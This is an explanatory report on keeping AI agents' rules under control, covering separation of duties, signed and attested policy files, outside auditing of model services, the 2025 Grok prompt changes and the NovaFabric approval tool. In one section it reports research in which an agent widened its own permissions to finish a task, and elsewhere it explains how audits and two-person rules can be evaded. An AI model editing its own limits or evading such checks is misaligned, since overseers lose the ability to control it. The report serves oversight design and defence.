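# Separation of duties and attested policies in AI agent platforms

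## Background: an agent's rules, who can change them and how a change is detected

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides on actions and carries them out through tools, such as a mailbox, a database or a bank's payment interface. An agent platform is the software and services that run agents, give them tools and enforce limits on what they do. The platform's operator is the organisation, or its staff, with administrative access to it. The operator sets most of the agent's rules, meaning its prompts, permissions, guardrails, approval limits and logging settings. People outside usually have to take those rules on trust, but two techniques reduce how much trust they need. Separation of duties, from accounting, divides a sensitive task so that no one person or program can complete it alone. Attestation, from computer security, gives a remote party signed evidence of what a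 machine has loaded, and that evidence can cover the rules as well as the software.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a bookkeeping company, the operator, runs an agent that pays invoices for its clients. The agent reads each invoice, matches it with a purchase order and pays the supplier from the client's bank account. Under the contract, it may pay up to 1,000 dollars by itself, and an employee of the client has to confirm anything larger. The clients rely on the agent's rules but can't see them. The rules are spread across at least seven places.

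| Rule | What it does for the invoice agent | Who normally edits it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Affects how well the agent reads invoices and spots forged ones | The model's provider; the engineer who selects the model |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | Tells the agent to match invoices with purchase orders | Product staff |
| Tool permissions | Open the mailbox and the bank's payment interface to the agent | Platform administrator |
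| Policy file | Lists permitted payees and accounts | Security engineers |
| Guardrail code | Screens invoices for hidden instructions | Developers or an outside vendor |
| Approval limit | Sends payments above 1,000 dollars to a human | Finance manager |
| Logging settings | Determine which actions leave a record, and for how long | Operations staff |

A model may or may not follow its prompt, but a program called the policy engine enforces the policy file. The file holds the part of the agent's rules that people have written in a form a program can enforce. The engine checks each proposed action against these rules and allows or refuses it. A guardrail is a program that screens an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls. Many guardrails use a second model, so they can misjudge too. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems that also examines five commercial agents,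 found that those products tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users cannot always control these guardrails.

The right-hand column describes the intended editors, but an administrator with full access to the servers can edit every row from the second down, and can usually affect the top one as well by pointing the agent at another model. A text editor is often enough, because an assistant's configuration is usually stored in ordinary files, as *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026) observes. The paper sorts settings by what they affect. Verbosity is a behavioural setting. Tools and network access are capability settings, because they change what the assistant can do later. Permissions and approval policy are authority settings, because they change who can approve actions and what anyone can observe. The invoice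 agent's approval limit is therefore an authority setting, and it deserves more protection than the tone of the agent's emails, even if both are set in the same file.

A rule can also change without anyone at the operator changing anything. Providers sell access to models under names, and some names are aliases that the provider moves to newer versions. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) give the example of "deepseek-chat", which has stayed available since May 2024 while DeepSeek moved it through several model versions. Of the nine providers they examined, two published a central list of the dated version each alias currently points to.

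### Three kinds of silent change

A silent change is a change to the rules that nobody discloses to the people relying on them and that those people cannot readily detect. Abraham and Bucknall define "silent update" more narrowly, as a change that materially affects what users experience and lacks public disclosure. The definition here also covers changes that the company's own managers don't know about. For example, the invoice agent's approval limit could go from 1,000 to 10,000 in three ways, which call for different defences.

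An employee may act against company procedure. For example, an engineer with a friend among the suppliers could raise the limit on Friday evening, let a padded invoice through and restore the old value before Monday. Separation of duties suits this case well because the company is harmed along with the client, so it has reason to want a control that would have stopped the engineer.

The company may also make the change itself without telling its clients. For example, confirmations slow payments down, so the managers agree to set the confirmation threshold at 10,000. One engineer proposes the change, another approves it, and the ticket records both names. The internal controls have all worked as designed, but the clients don't know about the change. They can detect it only with evidence that does not depend on the company's word, and such evidence is scarce. Abraham and Bucknall checked nine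 providers and seven companies that host other firms' models. They found no provider that published enough information for an outsider to verify that the system it serves is the one its safety documents describe. A single rater did the scoring, and a co-author audited the evidence. The study covers only what outsiders can see, so a provider with excellent internal records could still score zero on this point.

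An agent may alter its own rules, and it needs only a settings tool and a helpful model to do so. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, report that a user asked an agent to create a file in a directory where it had no write permission. The agent added the directory to its own list of permitted locations and then wrote the file. In their tests, with no safeguard in place, a frontier model saved a wider limit on 25 of 72 requests. Every request told the agent that it might change its settings, and half of them named the change, so the tests mostly measured compliance. On the requests that only described a goal, the model saved a wider limit in 8 of 36 cases.

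A prohibition in the prompt was only partly effective. It stopped requests that used the same wording as the prohibition but let others through. A check inside the settings tool worked better. In 167 test cases across two models, the models attempted a forbidden change in 65 cases, and the check blocked every attempt. An agent with command-line access could still bypass the tool and edit the settings file directly. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* states the general rule that an assistant must never approve changes to its own authority, which amounts to separation of duties with the agent as one of the parties.

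### Why access control is not enough

Access control is the usual way to protect a setting. The system keeps a list of who may do what and refuses any request the list does not permit. The bookkeeping company could allow only the finance manager to edit the approval limit, which would prevent most employees from changing it.

But an administrator who maintains the list and lacks the right to edit the limit can grant himself that right, change the limit, and then remove the right. If he also maintains the logs, he can delete the three entries that record these steps. He may not even need the right, because the limit is stored in a file or database, and he can bypass the settings page by writing directly to the disk.

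*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes discretionary and mandatory access control. A discretionary policy can let users who have access pass it on to others and even change the rules governing access. A mandatory policy is stricter and forbids both, but the organisation can exempt subjects it trusts, so a smaller group can still change the rules. The catalogue also calls for organisations to log every use of privileged functions. This helps only if the person using those functions cannot edit the log or switch it off, and the invoice agent's logging settings are part of its rules.

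### Dividing the power to change a rule

Accountants separated duties long before there were computers. In an accounts department, one clerk prepares a payment voucher, another approves it and a third issues the cheque, while someone else compares the books with the bank statement. These roles need not be permanent. A clerk may prepare vouchers in the morning and issue cheques in the afternoon, as long as she never issues a cheque for a voucher she prepared. In the two-step version, which software teams and banks call maker-checker, one party proposes a change and a different party approves it.

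David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned this practice into a model of computer security in 1987. Military security models of the time dealt mainly with secrecy. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about integrity, that is, about whether the data are correct and whether only proper procedures have altered them. Their model works as follows:

- The system marks the data whose correctness matters as constrained data items. The invoice agent's approval limit would be one.
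- Users never edit these items directly. They run transformation procedures, programs that someone has certified to take the data from one valid state to another. A small "change limit" program would be one, and it would reject a negative limit or one without a ticket number.
- The system keeps a list of permitted triples, each made up of a user, a program and the data the program may touch. It authenticates the user and refuses any combination that is not on the list.
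- Each program appends enough information to a log for someone to reconstruct what happened.
- Only the person who certified a program may alter the list of people entitled to run it, and that person may not run it.

The last rule prevents administrators from giving themselves access by barring whoever grants the right from using it. The paper quickly drew attention, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records that computer-security bodies convened a three-day meeting in response to it in October 1987. The model relies on the major assumption that the data can be reached only through the certified programs. It does not cover a database administrator who opens the table and types 10,000.

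Present-day control catalogues set out the same idea as formal requirements. In NIST's SP 800-53, control AC-5, "Separation of Duties", requires an organisation to identify and document which duties need separating, and to define access rights that support the separation. The explanatory text adds that the staff who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions, so the administrator in the example above would no longer control the log. Under AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization", the system must require approval from two authorised people before it executes any command or action that the organisation designates. In the same catalogue, CM-5, "Access Restrictions for Change", applies dual authorization to changes in system components. Both people should have the skill to judge whether the change correctly implements what was approved. The software would still accept an approval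 from someone who had not read the change, but that would defeat the purpose of the control.

The organisation decides what each of the three controls covers. AC-5 applies to the duties it has listed, and AC-3(2) to the commands it has designated. A company can comply with both for its payroll system without ever considering its invoice agent's prompt. The first question about any claim of separated duties is therefore which changes the separation covers.

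One lasting weakness of the arrangement, even where it covers the right things, is collusion. Two people who agree to cheat can satisfy any two-person rule, and NIST claims only that AC-5 helps against abuse *without* collusion. For AC-3(2), NIST suggests rotating the duties so that a dishonest employee cannot count on the same partner every time, which makes collusion harder to arrange but does not rule it out.

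Separation of duties can also fail when one person has two accounts, because the rule applies to people but software counts accounts. Second accounts are common. SP 800-53 has a control requiring administrators to use an unprivileged account or role for everyday work, so an honest administrator may well have two logins. Unless the approval system knows that both belong to her, she can propose a change with one and approve it with the other. When several people share one account, the log records an approval that nobody can trace to a person. Agents add to the problem. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. An approval made with a shared key might have come from an employee, a script or the agent that requested the change.

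Some emergencies can't wait for a second approver, such as a payment run that fails at night while suppliers are waiting. NIST tells organisations to weigh the risk of such delays before they introduce dual authorisation, and its control AC-3(10) provides for an audited override, which designated roles may use under conditions defined beforehand. An override does little damage if somebody reviews it the next day, but if engineers use it every week because it is quicker, it has replaced the rule, even if the written procedure hasn't changed. Auditors therefore check whether a control worked throughout a period, which they call its operating effectiveness, as well as whether it was designed well.

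### Fingerprints and signatures

When the bookkeeping company's managers jointly approve the higher limit, none of these controls alerts the clients. The clients need a way to detect the change, and its simplest component is a hash.

The operator might keep the approval limit as one line in the policy file. A hash function turns that file into a short fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives 64 characters whatever the length of the file. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice any change to the file gives a different one. Changing the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 gives a hash that bears no resemblance to the old one. Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment changes the hash just as thoroughly, so a different hash shows that the file changed but not whether the change matters.

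*Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends using hashes this way for system prompts. A registry stores the hash of each approved prompt, and software compares it with the hash of the running prompt every time the agent is invoked. A mismatch raises an alert and suspends the agent. An engineer who edits the prompt on the server without approval would set off the alert, but an administrator who can also write to the registry or replace the comparison software could avoid it.

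A digital signature links the file's hash to a signer. The finance manager signs the hash with a private key that only she can use, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. A client could then confirm that the finance manager approved the version with 1,000 in it, but would still not know whether the platform is using that version. The server may keep the signed file in one folder and run a different file from another, and the signature on last year's file remains valid after this year's file has replaced it.

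### Evidence from the hardware

Nothing so far links the approved file to the running system. A component on the machine must report what was loaded, and the administrator must be unable to forge that report. A trusted execution environment (TEE) serves this purpose. It is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose contents the machine's administrator should be unable to read or alter. This protection depends on the chip, so anyone who relies on a TEE trusts the chip's design and its maker instead of the administrator.

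When the operator starts the policy engine inside a TEE, the hardware or the platform beneath it computes and records a hash of what it is loading. This hash is called the measurement. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an attestation architecture published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes how measurements can form a chain. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the core of the operating system, and each layer is measured before it starts. The bootloader must not be able to alter its own recorded measurement.

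For the invoice agent, the chain would have to continue to the policy engine and then to the policy file. If it stops at the engine, and the engine fetches the approval limit from a database after starting, the limit can be raised from 1,000 to 10,000 without changing the measurement. Similarly, if the engine can load a new policy file without restarting, a measurement made at start-up will soon be out of date.

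An attestation is a signed statement from a TEE that reports its measurements to someone elsewhere. The hardware holds the signing key, which the operator can't access, and the manufacturer vouches for the key. In the terms of Birkholz and colleagues, the machine is the attester and produces evidence, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party uses the verifier's result to decide what to do. Each client of the bookkeeping company is a relying party, and could run its own verifier or share one with other clients. To prevent the operator from replaying an attestation from before the change, the verifier commonly sends a fresh random number for the TEE to include in the signed statement.

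The verifier also needs a reference value, which is the measurement it expects, to compare with the attested one. The client gets this value by computing the hash of the policy file that the contract describes, with the limit at 1,000. On Monday the attested hash matches. On Tuesday the operator loads the file with the limit at 10,000, so the attested hash no longer matches, and the client can tell its bank to hold payments until somebody explains the mismatch. An attested policy is one whose hash is covered by an attestation, so that a verifier can tell which policy the machine loaded.

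*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests making the response automatic by binding the agent's credentials to hashes of the system prompt and tool list, the model's identifier and the state of the agent's memory. Any change to these would invalidate the credentials and force a new authorisation. If the binding also covered the policy file, the invoice agent would lose its access to the bank as soon as anyone, including the agent itself, changed the limit. The paper offers such binding as a direction for research. One difficulty, as the spelling-mistake example shows, is that even correcting a comma would cut off payments, and operators would soon switch the system off.

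The comparison is only as trustworthy as the source of the reference value. A client who asks the operator for the current value every morning will receive the new file's hash on Tuesday, and the two values will match. *RFC 9334* treats the provider of reference values as a separate role but lets one organisation hold several roles, so an operator can follow the architecture and still vouch for itself. As in accounting, whoever loads the policy should not be the only one who decides which policy is expected. Publishing reference values in a transparency log, a public append-only record in which outsiders can detect a removed or altered entry, at least makes it hard for the operator to change them unobserved.

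A matching hash shows that the machine loaded this file, but not that the file is a good one. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge this when they write of verifying that a system is in a good state "(for some value of 'good')". The client's file might cap each payment at 1,000 and set no daily total. A supplier could then split a bill of 9,000 into ten parts and be paid without any confirmation, and every attestation would still match. The match also does not establish that all payments pass through the policy engine, because a second set of bank credentials in another program would not appear in the measurement.

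Even a sound policy file that is correctly loaded and impossible to bypass does not guarantee that the model will use good judgement. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so proof of what an agent is does not guarantee how it will behave. The invoice agent, with its limit attested at 1,000, can still pay a forged invoice for 950.

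## The unreviewed changes to Grok's prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok on its own website and on Musk's social network X, where Grok answers users in public. Twice in the first half of 2025, somebody changed Grok's system prompt in a way that xAI afterwards disowned. A third failure followed in July, and xAI put that one down to old instructions that a software update had brought back into use. Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from xAI.

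### February and May 2025

In February, users on X noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could read it because xAI left the prompt open for users to review (Fortune, 2025). Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change and said an employee had pushed it without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. He also said that xAI reverted it once people pointed it out and that Musk was not involved.

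According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change. xAI therefore had some kind of review in February, but the reviewers may have approved the line without reading it properly, or the line may have gone live without needing their approval. VentureBeat reported that Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could change Grok's prompt without review.

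The change in May was much more noticeable. On 14 May, Grok began to answer unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim about attacks on white farmers. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, what a baseball player had earned, and what had happened in a wrestling match. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?", and Grok replied about South African farmers (Newsday, 2025).

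xAI published an explanation late the next day, and VentureBeat reprinted it. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, the company said, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever added it had circumvented xAI's code review for prompt changes. xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share files along with the history of every edit. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems had missed.

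### What outsiders could confirm

Outsiders could confirm how Grok behaved. CNBC and Gizmodo independently reproduced the replies, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). This was useful because X then appeared to delete the originals. Golbeck inferred that someone had hard-coded the answer, since a chatbot's answers normally vary and Grok kept making nearly identical points.

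Her inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show who gave permission. A change that managers had ordered would have produced the same replies as one made by an employee at night. xAI's explanation did not name the person, quote the inserted text or describe how the person got round the review, so the public had only the company's word that the change was "unauthorized" and the review "circumvented". The public therefore could not tell whether an employee had acted against procedure or the company was disowning its own decision, though this isn't evidence that xAI's managers ordered the change.

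Grok's own statements are not reliable evidence of who changed its prompt. It replied to CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the claim, replied to other users that it had instructions to treat the claim as real, and later blamed a "rogue employee". A language model has no record of who edited its prompt, but it can still generate a plausible account of the edit.

The evidence from February is better, because users saw the instruction and xAI confirmed it. But the prompt was not the only thing that shaped Grok's answers. The Decoder found that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer after xAI removed the instruction. In tests from April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected controls besides the prompt, such as further training of the model. When someone asked xAI to be open about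 those too, Babuschkin answered, "Good point".

### Published prompts and running prompts

The prompt on GitHub is the one the company says it is running. The server uses a separate copy, and nothing ensures that the two match, just as nothing ensured that the invoice agent's server ran the signed policy file.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI updated Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Senators complained in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025) that Grok had repeated a trope common among neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour.

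Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation, which blamed a code update. xAI said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July it updated code that the bot depended on, and that the update unexpectedly fed deprecated instructions into the bot. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Anyone reading the repository would have blamed the new line instead. Musk had offered a different explanation on 9 July, when he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

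xAI quoted some of the old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this text appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. It may be older than the repository. Even so, on xAI's own account the bot was following instructions in July that the repository had never shown, less than eight weeks after the company had promised to publish its prompts.

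Willison also noted that xAI updated the repository by hand, and he urged the company to update it automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. Automation would prevent forgotten updates, but an administrator could still deliberately publish one prompt and run another. Preventing that requires a log that binds published software to running software, like the one behind Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which a later section describes.

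Publishing the prompt has been useful for changes that xAI was willing to declare. Shortly after its release in July 2025, Grok 4 turned out to search X for Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. When xAI adjusted the prompt to stop this, Willison (2025) could link to the exact edit, which told Grok to rely on its own analysis, not the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. The episode also shows that a prompt can reveal little about a model's behaviour, since The Decoder observed that Grok 4's official prompt had never told it to consider Musk's views.

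xAI has not visibly kept the repository up to date in 2026. In a copy of xAI's GitHub page from autumn 2025, the latest update to the prompts dates from 2 September. In a copy from September 2026, xAI's page gives 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update, although the company had updated three of its other repositories as recently as 10 September 2026. Either Grok's prompts stayed the same for almost ten months or xAI stopped publishing the changes. The first seems unlikely for a product whose prompt xAI had edited several times in the summer of 2025, but the repository alone cannot settle it.

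Other observers' descriptions of xAI's openness about its prompts changed over the same period. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts. Of the eight companies in that assessment, only xAI and Anthropic published any system prompts. Anthropic published those for its website and mobile apps but not for the interface it sells to developers, and it left out the descriptions of the tools the model can use. By 2026, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat systems. In July 2026, xAI did release the code of its coding agent, Grok Build, including the agent's prompts. As Willison (2026) noted, it released everything in a single commit, so readers can't see how the prompts had changed before then.

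### Review and monitoring

Outsiders cannot test xAI's promise of compulsory review because the company has not described how it would work. xAI says that reviewers missed a bad change in February and that someone bypassed them in May. This suggests that reviewers would have to read what they approve, and that the server itself would have to refuse any prompt that lacks an approval. A later section describes NovaFabric, which applies maker-checker to agents.

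These two defences would not have prevented the July failure if they covered only the prompt file. According to xAI, an update to other code brought the old instructions back, so nobody needed to edit the prompt. A review rule would have to cover every program that can add text to the model's input, which could be a lot of programs on a large service.

The monitoring team is easier to judge, because the public can see how long a failure lasts. In May, before the team existed, xAI corrected the bot on the day of the change. In July, 16 hours passed between the update and the shutdown. The comparison is rough, since the offensive replies may not have begun straight away and xAI may have needed time to find the cause, but it does not suggest that the new team made the response faster. A team that watches answers can also catch only those that look wrong, so it would miss a well-written reply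 that leaves out every source critical of Musk.

### Testing a service from outside

If a company's published prompts may be incomplete, outsiders could try to detect changes by questioning the system and analysing its answers. Researchers have mostly studied a related problem, in which a company sells access to one model and secretly serves a cheaper one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the main methods for detecting this substitution. They assumed that the provider may try to evade the audit, and that the auditor can see only the replies to its prompts and any extra data the provider chooses to return.

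In many of the tests, the cheaper model was a quantised copy of the original, which stores the model's numbers with less precision to save memory and computing time. It behaves almost like the original, so it is a good stand-in for a small change. Four simple methods did badly in the tests.

| Method | What the auditor does | What Cai and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Trains a program to tell the original's answers from the quantised copy's | Between 48.7% and 51.7% correct, where guessing would give 50% |
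| Identity questions | Asks "Who are you?" and similar questions, 500 times per model | Models named their family, but fewer than 5% of answers about size or quantisation were right; a line in the system prompt could make a model claim another identity |
| Benchmarks | Compares scores on standard tests | Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its quantised copy 77.8% |
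| Exact comparison | Makes the service and a local copy always choose the likeliest next word, then compares the texts | No exact match in 100 questions, even though both supposedly ran the same model |

The classifier had done much better on larger differences. In the earlier work that Cai and colleagues built on, it reached about 98% when distinguishing between different models and about 80% when distinguishing between larger and smaller models of the same series.

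A fifth method compares whole collections of answers statistically. The auditor collects one sample from a trusted copy of the model and another from the service, and calculates a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the trusted copy, whose distribution is $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the service, whose distribution is $Q$. The function $k$ counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If both samples come from the same distribution, answers resemble each other as much across the samples as within them, and the three terms cancel. Chance alone produces some discrepancy, so the auditor shuffles the two samples together 1,000 times and recalculates the discrepancy each time. The test raises an alarm if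 at most 5% of the shuffles give a discrepancy as large as the real one.

Cai and colleagues ran this test on answers of up to 50 tokens to 25 prompts. They repeated each comparison 100 times to estimate the test's power, the share of real substitutions it detects. A power of 0.05 is worthless because the test also raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has been substituted. For the smaller models, the power was below 0.2 and usually close to 0.05, even when the quantised copy generated every answer. The test worked better on the larger models, but its power fell to about 0.05 when the quantised copy generated only 20% of the answers and the original model generated the rest.

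Log probabilities gave a stronger signal. They are the probabilities, on a logarithmic scale, that a model assigns to each token it might write next, and they shift when the model's internal numbers change, even if the visible answer stays the same. But the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, which rules out closed models, and differences in hardware and software also change the values slightly. The provider must also return the log probabilities, and four of the 11 services Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025 returned none.

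### Newer tests, and changes over time

Nobody outside xAI has a trusted copy of Grok with its correct prompt, but an outsider can record how the service behaves today and compare that with how it behaves next month. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) formalises this approach and counts changes to the system prompt among the modifications that services undergo. Its experiments cover live services and changes to models, such as further training and the removal of some of their connections. If the operator added the rule before the auditor's first reading, however, both readings reflect its effects and the test finds nothing.

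The choice of test questions also matters. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every service, and contrasts this with B3IT, which looks for prompts for which two or more next tokens are almost equally likely. Even a slight change may then alter the output, but the auditor has to find such prompts for each service and may have to look again after every change. A fixed set avoids that work but probably makes the auditor easier to recognise. Cai and colleagues warn that a provider could detect known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

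*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes the largest monitoring effort of this kind, in which researchers queried 189 live endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. Since no provider told them when changes happened, the researchers had to choose their own threshold. They reported a change only when the signal exceeded its running average by at least 12 standard deviations and was also large in absolute terms.

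The threshold has to be that extreme because hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints produces 4,536 readings a day. Applying a test with a 5% false-alarm rate to each reading would produce about 227 false alarms daily. Raising the threshold eliminates these but means missing small real changes. An alarm also doesn't reveal what caused it. When the researchers asked some providers about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

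*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) studies relays, which resell access to other companies' models. It covers 16 models from 10 families. Its method compares a relay with a reference endpoint that serves the claimed model, to determine whether the relay serves the model it advertises, which model answers, and what share of requests goes to a substitute. This suits cases where the genuine model is sold elsewhere, but Grok's bot on X has no second seller to compare it with.

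### Why small, occasional and targeted changes escape

All these tests compare two sets of answers that already vary by chance. A small change shifts the answers less than chance does, so the auditor needs many samples to detect it.

A change that affects only some requests is even harder to detect. If the altered system answers a share $q$ of the requests and the original answers the rest, the auditor sees the mixture $(1-q)P + qP'$, where $P'$ is the distribution of the altered system's answers. This mixture differs from $P$ by $q(P'-P)$, so the discrepancy above, which is a squared quantity, is multiplied by $q^2$. With $q$ at 0.2, the discrepancy falls to 4% of its full size, and the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect it. The collapse in power that Cai and colleagues measured at 20% is consistent with this.

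Targeted changes are even harder to detect, because tests that don't trigger the change can't reveal it. Suppose someone adds a line to the invoice agent's prompt telling it to accept any invoice from one particular supplier. The agent handles every other invoice exactly as before. If that supplier sends one invoice in 10,000, an auditor who tests 1,000 randomly chosen invoices has about a 90% chance of never triggering the added rule. The auditor would need about 30,000 invoices for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, and one odd approval among them would look like an ordinary mistake.

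Grok's change in May affected answers on unrelated topics, perhaps by accident. Golbeck thought that whoever made it had blundered, causing the answer to appear far more often than intended. If the answer had appeared only when users asked about South Africa, the change might have lasted much longer. The February instruction did concern a single topic, but its text in the prompt revealed it.

Rules that a policy engine enforces are easier to test from outside than rules that a model interprets. A client of the bookkeeping company could submit a test invoice for 1,001 dollars and see whether the agent asks for confirmation. If the agent pays without asking, that single test is enough to show that the rule wasn't enforced. But a test on Wednesday would miss a limit that somebody raised only for the weekend, and an operator who recognised the test invoice could treat it differently.

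Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method lets users reliably audit a provider determined to deceive them, and they see more promise in trusted execution environments. In their trial with a small Llama model, running the service inside one reduced throughput by less than 3% under heavy load but increased the wait for the first token of each reply by about 16%. They see the provider's need to agree to offer attestation as the main obstacle.

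## Requiring a second person to change an agent: NovaFabric

External tests can detect a changed rule only after it has taken effect. Maker-checker acts earlier by holding the change until a second person approves it. xAI says somebody bypassed its review for prompt changes, so the protection depends heavily on which program enforces the approval requirement and who can switch that program off.

NovaFabric is open-source software that records what AI agents do. It saves each run as a folder of files, which the operator can sign and replay later. It also keeps a registry of the parts an agent is made of and applies maker-checker to changes in that registry. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), who created the software, describes version 0.107.0 in *NovaFabric*, a preprint from October. He checked the text against the source code but ran no new experiments, and nobody outside the project has yet confirmed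 that the approval rules work as described. In November the maintainers still labelled the software, then at version 0.109.0, as beta. They listed the approval gates as usable and the server mode and web dashboard as experimental.

### From proposal to production

In September, in an earlier paper also titled *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) listed seven kinds of registry entry, including prompts, tools and models. The registry identifies each version by a number and a SHA-256 hash. Suppose the bookkeeping company's purchase-order system will be down for a week. An engineer writes a new prompt that lets the invoice agent accept invoices from regular suppliers without a purchase order. The prompt then goes through these steps:

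1. The engineer registers the new prompt. The registry accepts it only with the status "development".
2. He proposes promoting it to "production", gives his identity and signs the proposal with his private key.
3. The finance manager reads the prompt and signs an approval with her own key. Her approval applies to this proposal and no other.
4. NovaFabric checks both signatures against a list of trusted signers. The list, which the operator keeps, states which public key belongs to which identity and whether that identity may propose or approve. If both signatures belong to the same identity, NovaFabric refuses the promotion.
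5. Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used policy engine, checks the promotion against the company's written rules. A further gate checks the prompt's scores on evaluation tests.
6. NovaFabric changes the prompt's status to "production" and adds an entry to its audit log. It logs refusals as well.

Each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Anyone who alters an old entry therefore breaks the chain at that point, unless they also recompute every later hash. A person with full control of the file could do that, so the company needs a copy of the log that this person can't edit. NovaFabric can export the log to a security-monitoring system for this purpose.

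The promotion changes a status in the registry, so it protects the invoice agent only if the agent takes its prompt from there. If the agent reads a text file on the server, the engineer can edit that file and skip all six steps. An auditor could detect this afterwards by comparing the approved prompt with the one in NovaFabric's recordings, which by default keep the full messages that a Python agent sends to its model. But the agent keeps running when recording fails, so the recordings may have gaps. Signing them is optional, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check would catch.

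### Keeping one person from acting as two

Step 4 has to catch one person who signs under two identities. Before version 0.107, NovaFabric failed to do this for protected labels. A label is a name attached to one version of a registry entry, and moving a protected label to another version also takes two people. The old approval command created a new key for any name it had not seen before, so one person could propose a move under her own name and approve it under an invented one, and both signatures would be valid.

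Since version 0.107, both keys must already exist and be linked to an identity and a role in the list of trusted signers. For labels, NovaFabric now compares both the signers' identities and the fingerprints (short hashes) of their keys. Comparing only identities would let someone sign twice with a single key listed under two names, while comparing only keys would let someone with one key on a laptop and another on an office computer sign twice under the same name.

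One person can still pass both comparisons by holding two keys under two names. The second key might be a colleague's, or its name might be made up. A signature proves that someone used a key, but NovaFabric does not yet check that the signer has logged in as the person named, which Seyedkazemi Ardebili lists as planned work. For promotions to production, he describes comparing only identities, so the company has to make sure that no key appears on its list twice.

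### Routes that avoid the second person

Maker-checker is of little use if the engineer can reach production by another command. NovaFabric has several such commands, and until version 0.107 maker-checker did not cover all of them. NovaFabric now handles them as follows.

| Route to production | What version 0.107.0 requires |
|---|---|
| Register a prompt as "production" from the start | NovaFabric refuses |
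| Promote a prompt alone, from the command line | Explicit permission from a policy called "promote_direct"; the policy supplied with the software denies it |
| Promote it through the server, the dashboard or the separate command for prompts | The same permission, which the "force" option does not override |
| Roll back to an earlier version | No permission if the status history shows that this version was once in production; otherwise the same permission |
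| Use an administrator's access to the server | The same permission for any promotion |

NovaFabric depends on OPA to evaluate these policies. If OPA is missing, NovaFabric prints a warning and allows almost everything the policies would have checked. The exception is direct promotion, which it blocks. A company that forgets to install OPA therefore loses the policy check in step 5, but one person still can't promote a prompt alone.

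The exemption for rollbacks is useful because it lets the engineer on duty restore the old prompt when a new one fails at night. But once the lenient prompt has run in production for a week, any engineer with access to the rollback command can restore it months later without a second signature. xAI blamed its July failure on old instructions that had come back into use, so past approval alone does not make a version safe. The company could have a second person review every rollback the next morning, as with the emergency overrides in NIST's catalogue.

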